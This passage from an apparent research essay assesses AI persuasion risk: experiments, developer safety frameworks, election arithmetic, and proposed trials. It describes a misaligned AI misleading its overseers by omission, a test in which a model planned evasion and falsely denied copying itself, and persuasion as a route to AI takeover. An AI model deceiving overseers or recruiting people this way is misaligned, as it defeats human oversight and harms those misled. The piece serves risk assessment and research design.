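Wardle and colleagues point out that most experiments on AI persuasion don't measure users' trust in the chatbot beforehand. Those that do have conflicting results. Xu and colleagues found that favourable AI summaries had more influence on people who trusted AI, whereas in the ranked-choice voting experiment, people who trusted AI more were less susceptible to biased information. Neither experiment assigned trust at random, so people who trusted AI may have differed from the others in education or experience.

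Sasaki and Inaba's experiment comes closer to a proper test because it randomly assigned who had a friendly chat with Yuu first. Among people who saw Yuu give in, those who had chatted with it changed their attitude by 0.43 points more. But Yuu was a fellow listener rather than the persuader, and five turns of small talk about exercise or sleep are very different from months of reliance.

Velez and colleagues tested stealth arguments on people who had already used the chatbot for four weeks, and the arguments had little effect. Familiarity therefore isn't enough to make weak arguments persuasive, but it may still have helped. Every participant had the same four weeks with the chatbot, and an unfamiliar one might have had even less effect.

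Trust could increase a chatbot's influence without making its arguments more persuasive, because people may consult a chatbot more often if they trust it. If they asked it twice as many questions about how to vote, its total influence could roughly double. In the longitudinal studies, people did become more willing to seek advice from AI, but the studies covered personal advice, not politics.

### Reaching the public through leaders and journalists

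An operator could also use AI to try to persuade a few people whom many others follow, such as party leaders or journalists. The AI would first have to change what they say, perhaps through biased briefings, flattering advice or faked signs of public opinion. Their followers or readers would then have to respond to what they say.

Political scientists have good evidence that learning a party leader's position can change supporters' opinions. *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (Barber and Pope, 2019) used issues on which Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told he held, especially strong partisans and people who knew little about politics. In 2023, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested 24 policy issues and found that learning the leader's position often moved supporters more than arguments and evidence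 did. The arguments still worked on people who knew that their leader disagreed, which is further evidence against a backfire effect.

Even a small effect on each person matters when a leader reaches many people. An endorsement that moved a million followers by two points each would produce the same total shift in opinion as 200,000 AI conversations that each moved one person by ten points.

Schroeder and colleagues say domestic political elites are already major drivers of disinformation, and suggest that AI could strengthen these elites without persuading them of anything. They predict that if automated posts flood social media, users and ranking systems may fall back on signs of status such as fame and verified accounts, leaving ordinary people with a smaller audience. They also predict that readers might return to professional journalism, which could make the public better informed.

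Journalists can unintentionally spread a fake crowd's message. Josephine Lukito and Chris Wells reported in 2018 that most of the major American news outlets they examined had quoted tweets from the Russian operation's accounts, usually as examples of ordinary partisan opinion. A few quotations could reach far more readers than the accounts did, though they are not evidence that anyone changed their mind.

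It is much less certain that an AI could persuade leaders. They have advisers, donors and a public record to consider, and a politician who changes position for no visible reason may lose support. The experiments on leader cues supplied the leader's position, so they show how far followers can move but not whether an AI could change the leader's position in the first place.

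## Do AI risk assessments test the right kind of persuasion?

When AI developers and governments measure persuasion at all, they usually have ordinary people chat with a model and record their opinions a few minutes later. This gives them one of the numbers they need to estimate how AI persuasion would affect an election, but much less evidence about whether an AI could talk an official into something disastrous or mislead the people who supervise it.

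### What the companies test

The large AI developers publish frameworks listing the capabilities they consider dangerous enough to need safeguards before a model's release. OpenAI's first framework, a beta version from December 2023, tracked four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models acting autonomously, and persuasion. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion and tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It also lists five less-understood risks that OpenAI still researches, such as models deliberately underperforming in tests, but persuasion isn't one of them.

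OpenAI instead handles persuasion by setting rules for how its models behave, restricting their use in political campaigning and lobbying, and investigating misuse. It tracks only risks that it considers plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. A gradual shift in public opinion is hard to measure and isn't sudden, so these criteria almost certainly exclude it. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a question for society and regulators.

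OpenAI still uses the framework. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model. OpenAI has no critical threshold for persuasion. A ban on campaigning may limit how many people a propagandist reaches, but it doesn't show how persuasive the model is, and people who run open models can ignore it.

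OpenAI's earlier tests were narrow. According to Linch, contractors rated arguments that GPT-4o wrote for the forum r/ChangeMyView at about the 78th percentile of human arguments. The Zurich researchers' covert accounts, which also used GPT-4o, reached the 98th percentile on the forum itself. The two percentiles aren't directly comparable, because the first is based on raters' scores and the second on how often users changed their minds. The covert accounts could also lie about who they were, which OpenAI's test didn't cover.

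Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a critical level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions with people, to an extent that could reasonably lead to severe harm. Google calls this level exploratory. The same version added a lower tier for significant but not severe harm, which covers weapons and misalignment but not manipulation.

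The tests behind the manipulation level come from Akbulut and colleagues, who ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. The control group read cards that argued for one side, so the studies measure what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. On policy, the AI was better than the cards at changing opinions and getting people to say they would sign a petition, but it had no detectable advantage in getting them to donate. It did best on investments and worst on supplements. Results in India mostly differed from those in the other two countries.

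In some conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. It used at least one in 30.3% of its replies on policy, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only the hidden goal. Yet the extra manipulation usually made no detectable difference to how many people it persuaded. Counting manipulative sentences in a model's output is easy, but it would be a poor substitute for testing with people.

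The same goes for tests of whether a model is willing to persuade. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever tried to persuade people on plainly harmful topics. In August 2025, even the most cautious model had tried in about a quarter of cases. The change makes casual misuse harder, but it doesn't show what the models could do if someone removed their safeguards.

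Google's main measures of belief change would also miss a backfire. A person who starts out opposed counts as persuaded only if they cross the midpoint of a 0 to 100 scale. Someone who moves from 30 to 5 and someone who moves from 30 to 48 both count as not persuaded, although the first has become more opposed and the second has nearly reached the midpoint.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concludes that the model manipulated people more effectively than non-AI material did, but not significantly more than earlier models. It therefore stayed below the alert threshold, Google's early warning for the critical level. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also has a chapter on harmful manipulation, which includes independent testing. Its chapter on misuse safeguards has sections on cyberattacks and weapons but none on manipulation.

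King (2026) explains in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the critical level concerns direct interactions between people and AI, and that Google plans to study audio, video and AI agents next. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their studies only partly address the manipulation of groups or whole societies and did not test AI as a tool for producing campaign material. They also measured every outcome immediately after the conversation.

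Anthropic has published work on several parts of the problem. Linch cites its 2024 test of written arguments, in which Claude 3 was about as persuasive as human writers. A 2025 Anthropic system card, which describes a model's safety tests, has sections on blackmail and on whether the model complies too readily with an operator's harmful instructions. Such compliance matters for stealth persuasion because a company that wants its chatbot to argue covertly needs a model that will do so. Anthropic's figures on how often users discussed the 2026 elections are also some of the best public evidence on reach, though Anthropic didn't collect them to test persuasion.

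### Governments and international bodies

The UK AI Security Institute took part in the 2025 study of nearly 77,000 people, which tested overt conversation and followed some participants for a month. The study therefore provides better evidence than Google's studies on whether persuasion lasts.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines the risk more broadly. It gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who follow it must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Code's definition of manipulation covers attempts to influence high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations, but it leaves developers to work out how to test for either. The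 AI Act itself is narrower. Akbulut and colleagues note that it bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where these cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

China's Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory includes persuasion and manipulation among the seven risk areas in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews other people's research and runs no tests of its own. It covers more routes to persuasion than any company framework, including a biased writing assistant and AI companions that users become dependent on. It also calls for more research under realistic conditions and on systems that distribute content, such as social media platforms.

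The table summarises what these tests and documents cover.

| | Overt conversation | Reach | Retention | Indirect channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's current framework | Not tracked | Not tracked | Not tracked | Not tracked |
| Google's human studies | Yes | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's published work | Written arguments only | Partly, through usage data | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute's 2025 study | Yes | No | One month | No |
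| EU Code of Practice | Assessment required, method left open | Method left open | Method left open | Method left open |
| International AI Safety Report | Reviews experiments | Reviews limited evidence | Cites a two-month follow-up | Cites a writing experiment |

### Elections

Survey experiments are most useful for estimating the risk to elections, which depends on the average effect on ordinary people, how many people the persuasion reaches, and how much of the effect lasts. The estimate can then be compared with the margin of victory.

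Suppose a candidate is set to lose by 1 point in a state where 4 million people vote. That is 40,000 votes, and a campaign could reverse the result by getting just over 20,000 people to switch sides, since each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. If an AI conversation wins over 10% of the opponent's supporters it reaches, and half of them stay won over, each conversation is worth a twentieth of a switch. The campaign would need

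20,000 / 0.05 = 400,000 conversations,

or one with every tenth voter. Campaign texts can't deliver that when about 1% of recipients reply. A popular chatbot might, if enough of its users asked it about the race, and its owner wouldn't need a better model to do so.

A test that measures only the 10% can't distinguish these two cases. A model would get the same score in Google's studies whether nobody used it or half the electorate consulted it. That is reasonable for a measure of capability, but a risk assessment also has to consider who will use the model and for what.

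### A few well-placed people

Other disasters require the cooperation of only a few people, such as a technician with access to a power grid or an officer who can release a weapon. For these, the average effect of an argument can be seriously misleading. An argument that moves everybody by 2 points on a 100-point scale has the same average effect as one that moves one person in fifty from 0 to 100 and has no effect on the rest. Someone looking for an accomplice could recruit one with the second argument, but would find the first almost useless.

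What matters is the chance of at least one success. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of giving in, that chance is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each of 50 people has a 2% probability of giving in, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If each has a 0.1% probability, it is only 5%. The two individual rates would be hard to tell apart in an experiment. If researchers tried an approach on 150 people and none gave in, the true rate could still be 2%.

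The 64% figure assumes that people give in independently. Colleagues share training and attitudes, so they may resist or give in together. If an approach is equally likely to work on 4% of them or on none, the average success rate is still 2%, but the chance of at least one success falls to about 44%.

People also report suspicious approaches. Suppose an AI contacts its targets one after another, each attempt has a 2% chance of success and a 10% chance of leading to a report, and a single report ends the operation. The chance of succeeding before anyone reports it is

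0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10) ≈ 17%.

Reporting recruitment attempts protects an organization a great deal, even if it doesn't make individuals harder to persuade. An AI could partly avoid this safeguard by contacting everyone at once, which would be hard for a human recruiter. But if the planned act takes weeks to carry out, a report could still arrive in time to stop it.

None of the experiments provides a realistic value for *p*. Their participants signed petitions or gave up part of a small bonus, and researchers can't ethically try to talk people into real sabotage. Agreeing to sign a petition is weak evidence that someone would commit a crime, lose their job or put lives at risk. Experiments on the general public also leave out the screening, training and second signatures that protect many dangerous systems.

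Some ways of reaching such people don't involve argument. *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions executives who transferred millions to fraudsters who used AI-generated voices or video. The executives only had to believe they were dealing with someone they trusted, and didn't need to change their opinions about anything.

An AI could also change what people expect others to do. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) gives the example of convincing a general that all the other generals support a coup. A general who opposes the coup might still join if he thinks it will succeed. If enough generals reason this way, the false belief becomes true. The experiments on artificial crowds come closest to testing this, but their participants had nothing at stake if they guessed wrong about everyone else.

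### An AI that misleads its overseers

A misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers didn't intend, might try to persuade the people who decide whether to trust it to approve a risky piece of code, give it more access or ignore a warning. The risk depends mainly on how likely it is to obtain a harmful approval before somebody notices the deception. If it is caught even once, the developers might retrain it or shut it down.

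Overseers may be harder to mislead than survey participants in some ways and easier in others. They know the AI might be trying to deceive them, and they can check logs and consult colleagues. But they may also have worked with it for months, be short of time, and depend on it to explain work they can't fully check themselves. The AI could then mislead them without arguing for anything, for example by leaving an inconvenient result out of a summary.

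One experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes close to testing the right kind of persuasion. With a $30 incentive, 108 people spent half an hour on realistic tasks involving 40,000 words of documents. When the AI sabotaged their work, their error rate rose by 40 percentage points. This effect is far larger than any shift in political opinion from a typical conversation, probably because participants couldn't easily check the documents. Real overseers would have more time and tools, so the result isn't an estimate of how often they would be fooled.

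The same publication describes a test in which researchers told Claude Opus 3 to protect its goal at all costs and then asked whether it had copied itself to another server. Its private reasoning included a plan to be vague and redirect their attention, and its reply was that it couldn't copy itself. An overseer who believed this reply would have formed a false belief without hearing any argument for it.

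Company frameworks tend to split the risk of a misaligned model persuading people between two categories. Google treats harmful manipulation as misuse. For misalignment, it tests whether a model understands its own situation (Gemini 3 Pro passed 3 of 11 tests) and whether it can evade monitoring (1 of 4). Google's threat model for misalignment includes sabotaging people's decisions, but these tests don't measure whether a person would give in. A persuasive model that is bad at evading monitoring could score low on them and still persuade a tired engineer to make an exception.

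### Slow damage to public judgment

AI could also make people worse at judging what is true, even if it never changes average opinion. Some people might become overconfident because their chatbot agrees with them. Others might stop believing accurate news because they know how easily news can be faked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that manipulative content could erode trust in information systems, and Linch argues that people who believe false things would be worse at handling the arrival of superhuman AI.

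Risk assessments should measure how accurate people's beliefs are over several years, and whether their confidence matches their accuracy. If AI made supporters and opponents of a policy equally overconfident, average support for the policy would not show it.

Slow changes are also very hard to detect before a model's release. Suppose AI use lowered people's accuracy by 0.2 points a month on a 100-point scale, and none of the loss faded. After five years, the drop would be 12 points. If scores typically lie 25 points from the average, a one-month experiment would need about

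16 × (25 / 0.2)² = 250,000 people

in each group to have a good chance of detecting the change. (The 16 comes from the usual statistical standards for such a test.) An experiment lasting five years would need only about 70 in each group, but by then it might be difficult to find 70 comparable people who had avoided AI.

Google cites the slowness of manipulation harms and society's ability to defend itself as reasons not to recommend more expensive security for a model's weights, the numbers someone would have to steal to run the model without safeguards. It recommends the same security for its critical levels in manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons. Slowness is a fair reason not to go further, since it gives society more time to respond. But society can respond only if someone notices the harm, and neither OpenAI's criteria nor Google's short experiments are designed to find changes that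 take years.

### How much depends on superhuman persuasion?

Linch's essay, published by the research organization Forethought, makes the strongest case for worrying more about persuasion. He argues that AI's persuasive ability is already within the human range and could soon far exceed that of the best humans, and that superhuman manipulation is a key capability in many of the earliest and most likely routes to an AI takeover. His examples are an AI substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, not one that uses hypnosis or irresistible arguments.

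The takeover premise makes sense because an AI that doesn't yet control factories, soldiers or its own computers would have to get people to act for it. Many leaders have gained enormous power by winning over followers and allies, and an AI with similar skill could work on thousands of people at once. It could also build a relationship with each of them over months, which a ten-minute experiment can't test.

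The weakest step in the argument is probably the one from today's models to superhuman ones. The AI in the contest with elite debaters won mainly by writing more, and its lead vanished when the researchers slowed it down. At the rate Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025, a thousandfold increase in training computation would make a model only about 5 points more persuasive, though training specifically for persuasion could produce faster gains. These figures also come from short chats, so they may be a poor guide to how well an AI could build alliances.

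After new evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, Linch wrote that superhuman persuasion was somewhat less likely than he had thought to arrive before fully automated research. If automated research comes first, a misaligned AI might find ways to gain power that require less help from people.

Sceptics reply that intelligence doesn't remove all the limits on persuasion. Getting people's attention is difficult, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people hear competing views and may be more careful when they have something to lose by being wrong. It also reports that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated. That figure may be too low, since people often can't recognize AI text. In one study, participants mistook GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time after chatting with it for five minutes.

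Linch himself provides some of the best evidence for the sceptics. AI use in jobs that depend on persuasion looks about normal for office work and is much lower than among software engineers. If AI were already as good as professionals at most of what those jobs involve, employers would have good reason to adopt it faster. He therefore places current models between the average person and the average professional in real-world persuasion, although they do better in experiments.

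The two sides disagree less than it seems, because their best arguments apply to different scenarios. Scarce attention and competing messages are serious obstacles to swaying millions of strangers before an election. They are much weaker obstacles for an AI whose overseer reads its reports every morning, or for one that contacts an official privately while posing as a colleague, since opponents can't counter a message they don't know exists. For these scenarios, the sceptics would need other evidence, such as how often trained staff refuse and report unusual requests.

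That doesn't show that the private scenarios are likely. The fraud cases show that they can happen with money, but a fraudster needs only one careless employee, whereas taking over a country or an AI company would probably require many people to cooperate without anyone raising the alarm. A plan is less likely to work the more people it needs. If it needs five particular people and each has a 20% chance of going along, the chance that all five do is 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000. Superhuman persuasion matters most in such plans, because raising each person's chance to 80% would raise the chance that all five go along to about 1 in 3.

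### Which premises does the backfire evidence affect?

The failed replications are most relevant to elections. They remove one possible obstacle to persuading voters, but persuasion is still limited by how many voters a message reaches and how well they retain it.

The failed replications of the backfire effect have little bearing on whether AI could become superhuman at persuasion. They tested whether corrections strengthen the beliefs they are meant to correct, which can't settle how far the best possible argument could change someone's mind. A person slightly persuaded by an ordinary argument might be persuaded no further by a brilliant one, or might be persuaded much further.

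Backfire hardly matters when an AI needs to persuade only one person to help it. A target who becomes more hostile is no worse for the AI than one who ignores it, unless the hostile target is also more likely to report the attempt. Even if persuasion backfired on average, that wouldn't offer much safety, because one person in fifty could still agree to help while the other 49 became more opposed. Backfire also doesn't protect an overseer who trusts a misleading summary, because the overseer sees no opposing argument to react against.

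For slow damage to public judgment, the replications support Google's case for stopping at its current level of security. That case relies on confidence in society's defences, which makes sense only if people who have been misled can be corrected, and on average they can.

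## Which experiments would settle the question?

Researchers have mostly tested conversations, feeds and writing assistants in separate studies, on different topics and over different periods, so it is hard to say which could do the most damage. Three hypotheses are still plausible. Conversations may do more harm than feeds and writing assistants, because they change people's views so much. Feeds and writing assistants may do more, because they affect people who would never discuss politics with a chatbot. It is also possible that none of them does much harm at present, because few people hear a chatbot's arguments and the effects of feeds and writing assistants are small.

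A fair comparison needs a common measure, and the best is probably the intent-to-treat effect in ordinary use, measured three months after the exposure ends. A reasonable threshold for "much" would be a change of 0.05 standard deviations. In the basic income experiment, that would be roughly 1.5 to 3 percentage points of support. A shift in attitude isn't harmful in itself, so each trial should also test whether people's factual beliefs become less accurate.

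### Comparing the channels in one trial

In the most useful trial, researchers would give people a free app with a chatbot, a news digest, a writing assistant and a discussion board, and randomly divide them into six groups for six months. In five of the groups, the app would promote one side of the same little-known policy.

| Group | What the app does |
|---|---|
| Overt conversation | Offers a conversation about the policy once a month, and argues for one side if the user accepts |
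| Stealth mentions | Slips arguments into related conversations |
| Biased ranking | Puts news stories that favour one side higher in the digest |
| Biased writing assistant | Suggests points for one side when the user writes about related subjects |
| Apparent consensus | Uses AI accounts on the discussion board to make one side look popular |
| Control | Works normally |

Users must be free to ignore the offer of a conversation, because operators can't force anyone to talk. The researchers should pay people for completing surveys but not for using the app, since paying for use would inflate reach. They should also run pilots to find how strongly they can bias each channel before users start to leave. Otherwise the result could depend on how strongly they happened to bias each one.

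Researchers would use several questions to measure attitudes at the start, after one, three and six months, and three months after the bias stops. They would also test factual knowledge and offer people a real petition to sign. Velez and colleagues cancelled their last survey because the early effects were small. This one should go ahead even if that happens, because a biased digest might lead people to sources that continue to influence them.

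The results would support the view that indirect channels persuade more than direct argument if an indirect channel had a clearly larger lasting effect than both kinds of conversation, and the opposite view if the reverse happened. A shift of 0.05 SD or more in any group would rule out the hypothesis that neither has much effect.

### How many people would it take?

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level (two-sided), a trial needs a standard error about 2.8 times smaller than the effect. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. The stealth experiment had a standard error of 0.018 SD with 2,566 respondents, and the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. To detect an effect of 0.034 SD, researchers would therefore need

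2,566 × (2.8 × 0.018 / 0.034)² ≈ 5,600 respondents,

or about 2,800 in each of two groups. If the true effect were 0.02 SD, they would need nearly three times as many.

The new trial would need about 17,000 people to finish it, in six groups of 2,800. In the stealth experiment, 81% of participants answered the final survey, so the new trial would have to start with about 21,000. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million voters to get 3,160 people they could randomize. At that rate, the new trial would need about 33 million emails, but the voter files of the three states they used contained only 12.1 million usable addresses.

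Researchers could halve the sample by also randomizing which side the app favors. Within each of the five biased groups, the app would push half the users toward the policy and half away from it. The gap between the halves would be twice the effect of pushing one way, so each channel would need only a quarter of 5,600 people, or 1,400. Five channels and a control group of the same size would need about 8,400 people in total. The trial could also distinguish between two channels whose effects differed by about 0.05 SD.

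The drawback is that some people would hear arguments for what they already believe, so their views could not shift much further. The result would also average the effects of arguing in each direction, and comparison with the control group would show only roughly whether one side was more persuasive.

An index of several questions is a much better main outcome than a single yes-or-no question. In the stealth experiment, the standard error for support for a UBI payment was 1.36 percentage points, so detecting a change of 1 point would take about 37,000 people.

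### Letting people decline

Most experiments on overt conversation assign people to discuss politics, including people who would never choose to. De Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues (2019), in *Persuading the Enemy*, addressed the same problem in research on partisan news. They asked everyone whether they would rather read Fox News, MSNBC or the Food Network, then gave some people a randomly chosen article and let others pick. The Fox and MSNBC articles were nearly identical except for the text opposing or supporting marijuana legalization. Partisan articles had the most influence on people who would have chosen the Food Network.

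If AI conversations work the same way, multiplying their average effect by the share of people who accept one would overstate their effect on the population. Suppose 10% of people would accept, and a conversation would move them by 0.15 SD but everyone else by 0.38 SD. An experiment that assigns everyone to talk would find an average effect of about 0.36 SD, and multiplying by 10% gives 0.036 SD. The real effect on the population would be 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015 SD, less than half as much.

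In a choice trial, researchers would ask roughly 4,000 people whether they wanted a conversation about a policy, a conversation about something else, or none. They would give half of them what they chose and randomly assign the rest to a persuasive or a neutral conversation. They would measure everyone's attitudes immediately afterward and again after one and three months.

People may not answer a hypothetical question honestly. Conlon and Schwardmann gave participants a reason to answer honestly by carrying out one of the choices for a random 1% of participants. But they asked only which decisions people wanted to discuss with an AI, so a new trial would have to add the option of not talking to one at all.

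Some people will also refuse a conversation that researchers assign them. *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs* (2026) provides a way to estimate the effect on those who accept, if everyone who refuses gets the option they said they preferred. Suppose 40% of those who preferred no conversation go through with one when assigned it, and the whole group moves by an average of 0.08 SD. The effect on the 40% is then 0.08 / 0.40 = 0.2 SD.

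Researchers should measure acceptance rates by making offers in ordinary settings. Chen and colleagues advertised on Meta's platforms, offering people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. They had to assume that conversations would work as well on these people as on survey participants, although the survey participants seemed more willing to engage. For video advertisements, Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a survey effect would persist in the real world. The median answer was 14%, but the range was 1% to 60%, so expert judgment is a poor substitute for a choice trial.

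A low acceptance rate and a small effect on those who accept would count against the hypothesis that direct argument does more harm than indirect channels. If the acceptance rate multiplied by the lasting effect exceeded 0.05 SD, the hypothesis that neither does much harm would be wrong. If that product also exceeded the effects of indirect channels in the six-group trial, it would count against the hypothesis that indirect channels do more harm.

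### Repeating the conversation

The next trial would test whether effects accumulate. Participants would talk with an AI once a week for 12 weeks. The AI would argue for a policy in none, one, four or all 12 of the conversations and discuss neutral topics in the rest. Everyone who heard arguments would hear the last ones in week 12, so that each group's effect had the same time to fade. Researchers would survey all participants a week, a month and three months later. Half of those with several persuasive conversations would hear new arguments each time and half would hear the same ones, to test whether repetition alone has an effect.

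People will probably tolerate this schedule. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a trial in which researchers told participants to talk to a chatbot for at least five minutes every day for 28 days.

The results could differ widely depending on whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on immigration, one conversation moved people by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and 57% of that remained after five weeks. If the effect faded by the same proportion each week and every conversation worked as well as the first, 12 weekly conversations would move people by about 2.5 points, seven times as far as one. If the effects didn't accumulate at all, 12 conversations would move people no further than one. About 400 people per group should be enough to detect a difference of 0.1 SD soon after the last conversation.

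If 12 conversations had no more lasting effect than one, direct argument would look less dangerous. A lasting effect that kept growing would count against the other two hypotheses, provided people would have that many conversations without being paid. The researchers should keep surveying people who quit, since people tired of the arguments may be the most likely to quit.

### Adding an opponent

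In most of the experiments so far, only one side argues. During a real campaign, people may also hear from a rival AI or read a fact-check, and the effects might cancel out.

To test this, researchers would first influence people through either one conversation or two weeks of a biased news digest. Either one day or three weeks later, participants would talk to an AI arguing the other side, read a short fact-check or get no reply. A final survey would follow a month after that, so the trial would last about two months. Researchers would measure attitudes, factual accuracy and certainty, because two opposing campaigns could leave average opinion unchanged while making people more confused or more certain.

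Even if two opposing AIs are equally persuasive, their effects might not cancel out. If the first moves someone 10 points, half of that fades, and the second then moves them 10 points back, they end up 5 points closer to the second AI's position than they started. Some participants should also be free to skip the second conversation, because in ordinary life people who hear the first argument may never hear the reply.

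If replies wiped out the conversation's effect but not the digest's, that would count against direct argument. The opposite result would count against indirect channels. If a substantial effect survived the replies in either case, that would count against the hypothesis that neither has much effect.

### Testing for backfire again

The last trial would test for backfire on the issues people care about most, where it is most likely. Velez and Liu's experiments with insulting arguments did not settle whether backfire occurs there. The trial would randomly assign people to a civil, hostile or neutral conversation about either their most important issue or a minor one. Surveys a day, a month and three months later would show whether any hardening of views outlasted the initial anger.

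Better measurement would help a lot. If a belief question has reliability *r*, the average of *k* similar questions has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If the average correlation between questions is *r* = 0.4, a scale with five questions has a reliability of 0.77, and one with eight has a reliability of 0.84. The researchers should also survey everyone twice before the conversation to see how much answers change on their own.

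Wardle and colleagues recommend following up with people who resist, because some may leave with firmer false beliefs. They quote a participant in the conspiracy study who told the chatbot, "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses." Anger alone wouldn't prove that an argument had backfired.

If civil arguments made people hold their core beliefs more firmly, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis that direct argument does more harm than indirect channels. If civil arguments lastingly weakened those beliefs, indirect channels would lose one of their supposed advantages. If hostile arguments had a lasting backfire effect, that would count against the hypothesis that neither approach does much harm, because an operator could use insults to polarize people.

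### Consent and the Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich covertly used AI accounts to reply to 1,061 posts on r/ChangeMyView between November 2024 and March 2025. Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that 17% of replies from general-purpose models earned a delta, compared with 3% of human comments. Giving the models guesses about the user's age, politics and other traits raised this only to 18%. A model trained on past comments that had earned deltas did worse, at 9%.

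The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks because the researchers randomized posts between versions of the AI but not between AI and human replies. They also left out 583 posts because users had deleted them. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* adds that the study had no controls for bots, so some of the users counted as persuaded may have been language models.

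*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the AI comments and found that 43% claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or a history of trauma, and 65% appealed to personal experience. We therefore cannot tell how much of the comments' persuasive effect came from the arguments and how much from the false identities.

The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment ended. They argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that users of the forum invite counterarguments, and that they had checked every comment for harm. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university's ethics committee had given them non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The instructions for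 the AI that profiled users falsely stated that those users had given informed consent. The university later promised stricter reviews.

*Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) compares such research with medical trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers. The standards for those trials include showing that no other method would work, obtaining informed consent and protecting third parties. Under American rules, an ethics board can waive consent only if the risk is minimal, the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare, and the research isn't practicable without it. Participants should also get relevant information afterwards where appropriate.

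The Zurich researchers had a poor case for secrecy, because people can agree to a study without knowing which messages are part of it. Velez and colleagues warned participants that they might encounter persuasive information, but hid the topic. On Reddit, researchers could have asked moderators to help recruit volunteers willing to receive some AI replies over several months. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), one moderator said the forum was "very happy" to help researchers, especially those who ask first.

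Asking for consent may make people more suspicious and reduce the effects. Researchers could estimate by how much by randomly varying the detail in the consent warning, as long as even the shortest version mentions AI persuasion.

The trials proposed here need further safeguards. The discussion board should be closed to outsiders, so that its fake accounts can't mislead anyone who hasn't agreed to take part. The issue should not be on an upcoming ballot. Randomizing which side the AI argues also helps, since the trial would not push all its participants in one direction. The AI should use only accurate arguments, because in a six-month trial people might act on a false claim long before the researchers could correct it.

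Researchers could still study false claims in short sessions. The consent form in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) warned that information might be inaccurate, and the researchers corrected the false claims before participants left. A study that recorded months of ordinary conversations would collect details about health and family, so researchers should restrict access to the transcripts rather than publish them.

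A purpose-built app still can't reproduce the reach of a popular chatbot or social network. To study persuasion at that scale, researchers need the companies to cooperate and to guarantee their right to publish unfavourable results. Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders could detect covert persuasion without the companies' help by regularly asking chatbots the same questions and checking whether the answers change. This would show whether a company had started to steer its users, but not whether the steering had changed their minds.

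### Rare targets

None of these trials could show how likely an AI is to talk an official into sabotage or an engineer into ignoring a warning. Few people hold the relevant jobs, and volunteers know that nothing terrible will happen if they give in.

A realistic test would be unethical. One safer substitute is to let people make decisions with real but limited costs, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with donations from a bonus. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) used no deception. Participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity after talking to an AI, a person or nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how much they gave, but with only 150 people in each group, the experiment would probably have missed an effect smaller than about 0.3 SD.

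*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) uses another substitute, in which participants get advice from an AI with an undisclosed incentive. The researchers excluded extreme and illegal scenarios and explained the deception at the end. The participants were closer to the position of an overseer who relies on an AI's advice, but they had much less to lose.

Researchers can also use AI in place of the person being persuaded. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* had language models try to change the opinion of a simulated voter, played by OpenAI's o4-mini, and nearly all of them succeeded more than half the time. Such tests put nobody at risk and could help researchers compare models, but they measure how easily o4-mini changes its answer, which may have little to do with how a trained officer would behave.

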